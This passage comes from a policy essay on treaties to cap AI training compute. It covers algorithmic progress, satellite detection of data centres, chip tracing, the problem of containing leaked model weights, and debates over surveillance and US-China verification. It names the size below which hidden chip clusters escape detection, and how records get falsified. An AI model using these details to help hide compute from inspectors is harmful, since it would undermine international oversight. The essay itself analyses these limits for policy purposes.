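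The same chips become more useful as methods improve. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and measure it by how much less compute a given result needs each year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of a threefold reduction each year. After four years at that rate, a training run of 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP would match one that needs 81 (3^4) times as much today. That is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the amount that *AI 2027* gives for GPT-4, the leading model of 2023.

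The calculation assumes that the owner waits four years and then trains for a year, knows the best methods, and has enough memory for the model. It also assumes that progress helps small training runs as much as large ones and continues at the same pace under a treaty. A treaty would probably slow progress even without banning research, because researchers discover some improvements by experimenting on very large groups of chips.

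The rate matters most, and the estimates cited in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) range from three to 60 times a year. At ten times a year, the 16 chips would reach GPT-4's level in under two years, and at 60 times in about 13 months. The estimates probably differ partly because some count only better training methods, while others also count better data and later refinements.

GPT-4 is not very capable by current standards, and companies already give away better models, so the example does not show that a private owner would soon have something dangerous. But after eight years of threefold annual progress, the same chips could match a run that uses 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP today. Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would ban runs of that size for everyone.

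### How small a data centre can hide

Even a well-designed limit on AI computing fails if authorities cannot find the chips used to break it. Koopmanschap and Barten think authorities could control known chips and track new ones even under much lower limits. They are much less confident about finding existing chips that a country or company has hidden.

About 10,000 H100 chips use ten megawatts of electricity. They fit in a fairly small building, but the rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery they need make it look unusual from above. In a test, a program that recognises data centres in satellite pictures found every one above ten megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same sort of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit inside a 12-metre container and use an ordinary amount of electricity for a mid-sized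 business.

Satellites cannot enforce the limits in the draft treaty. Running at half capacity, 10,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days, and 1,000 would do it in just over three weeks. The draft would start monitoring at just over 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that groups of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. To find them, they would rely on sales records, informers and interviews with technicians.

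Records of who owns advanced AI chips are fairly good. Using public information, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million such chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million, or 5 per cent, untraced. Plan A assumes that 1.5 per cent would remain untraced, or about 300,000 chips if the share applies to the same total. Governments could do better than Epoch AI because they can demand private sales records. But smugglers falsify records, so even governments would probably miss some of the chips that have reached China illegally.

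The stock of hidden chips should shrink over time, because AI chips typically last only a few years and nobody could replace them if inspectors controlled every factory. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips, and a long public negotiation would give them time to do so.

These limits on detection are uncertain. The 10,000-chip figure rests on one piece of public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state that tried hard could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They also considered only whether the measures were technically possible, not whether laws, companies or governments would allow them.

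### When a dangerous model already exists

Barnett, who works at the same institute as Scher and colleagues, adds that it is much easier to prevent a dangerous model from being built than to contain one. Developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but someone can then run it on a few. The largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external disk. If a company trained a dangerous model and then deleted it, nobody could prove to other countries that no copies remained. Inspectors would then have to monitor every group of chips able to run it, even small ones.

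The draft treaty avoids this problem by assuming that existing models are harmless enough to leave alone. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that the models then available could not clearly speed up the creation of superintelligence. That assumption is getting weaker. Alexander expects open-weight models to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, which raised fears about hacking, within six to 12 months if the trend holds. He reports that the American government temporarily banned Fable until the company added safeguards, which no company can do for a model that is already on other people's computers.

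Methods of spreading training over many small sites would also force governments to monitor more widely. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored chips, permitting only smaller groups of them, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic patterns. The traffic checks would affect people with no connection to AI. Barnett thinks controls on computing would probably become infeasible if a single home graphics card could train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and say it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so".

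Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse because people cannot unlearn a method, whereas a later government can admit inspectors that an earlier one refused. He therefore wants governments to prepare while dangerous training still needs large data centres, even if they have not decided whether to stop such training.

### The dispute over surveillance

Critics of Plan A called it an "Orwellian dystopia" and a "global panopticon". Alexander replied that it would require inspections of factories and data centres, much as American rules already do for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies must register and admit inspectors, but other people hardly notice, and a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14. He expects chip rules to raise prices by a few per cent, while the price of a given amount of computing power falls by 30 per cent a year.

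The comparison with drug regulation works for the number of sites, since there are fewer chip factories than drug factories and larger companies own them. But Alexander admits that the drug rules cause shortages and take up a lot of doctors' and patients' time. His estimate that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile for irritating regulation is an impression. A chip expert he asked disagreed about how strict the present rules are, putting the starting point at the 20th percentile.

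He also argues that the critics had accepted similar rules without complaint, citing the American government's conditions for H200 sales to China. Those conditions also require sellers to identify their customers and check the customers' own clients and security. But they apply only to sales to China, while Plan A would apply to every large data centre in the world.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that an attempt at Plan A would fail by the plan's own standards and destroy things the paper's writer values. Some critics point to the provisions for home computers. Alexander answers that a tax on production is not surveillance and might never be necessary. That is fair about the tax, but regulators running a permit system would need to know how many unrestricted chips each factory made, and a government that feared forbidden training at home might want to know who bought them. Plan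 A does not require identifying buyers, but it gives a later government a reason to do so.

The ban on open-weight models affects privacy more than Alexander allows. He says it has nothing to do with surveillance, because nobody would check what people had on their computers. But someone who runs a model at home can ask it anything without a company seeing the question. Without new open-weight models, anyone who wanted the best AI would have to send questions to a company like OpenAI. Alexander describes how about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to report a user to the police, months before that user killed eight people in Canada. Plan A would require companies not to keep consumers' conversations, so privacy would depend largely on whether governments enforced this rule. Alexander worries that a less idealistic government might adopt the ban but drop the rule that companies must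 publish their methods.

His defence covers Plan A but not the draft treaty, which would track researchers' jobs and limit what they could publish. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse such powers, but reply that a race to superintelligence could be worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. Whether that justifies their plan depends on how likely superintelligence is. Restrictions on a few thousand researchers would seem reasonable to someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, as they invite governments to do, but not to someone who thinks the danger is remote.

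The effect on the software industry would also differ from the losses after the Snowden disclosures, because customers could not avoid the rules by changing supplier if the United States and China both applied them. Scher and colleagues admit that American companies would give up their technical lead under the draft treaty, but no Chinese company could legally take it. Both results depend on the two governments complying.

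### What governments have said about verification

Neither the United States nor China is known to have agreed to let the other inspect its data centres. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither country was worried enough about superintelligence to accept a halt, and they suggested starting with smaller steps to build trust. Even in Plan A's scenario, the idea stays outside mainstream politics until 2028 or 2029.

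The United States has moved towards checking other countries' chips, through its rule on remote access and the bill on location checks, but has not offered to let anyone check its own. China has treated American tracking proposals as a threat and has preferred its own chipmakers, whose products would be harder for Americans to monitor. According to a forecast by the AI Futures Project, Chinese leaders might nevertheless welcome a mutual deal, because their companies are behind and the deal would guarantee a tie. No Chinese official has endorsed that forecast.

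The best precedent for mutual inspection has also lapsed. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, inspected each other's nuclear missile sites under a series of treaties that began in the late 1980s. Russia suspended its participation in the last of them, New START, in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026.
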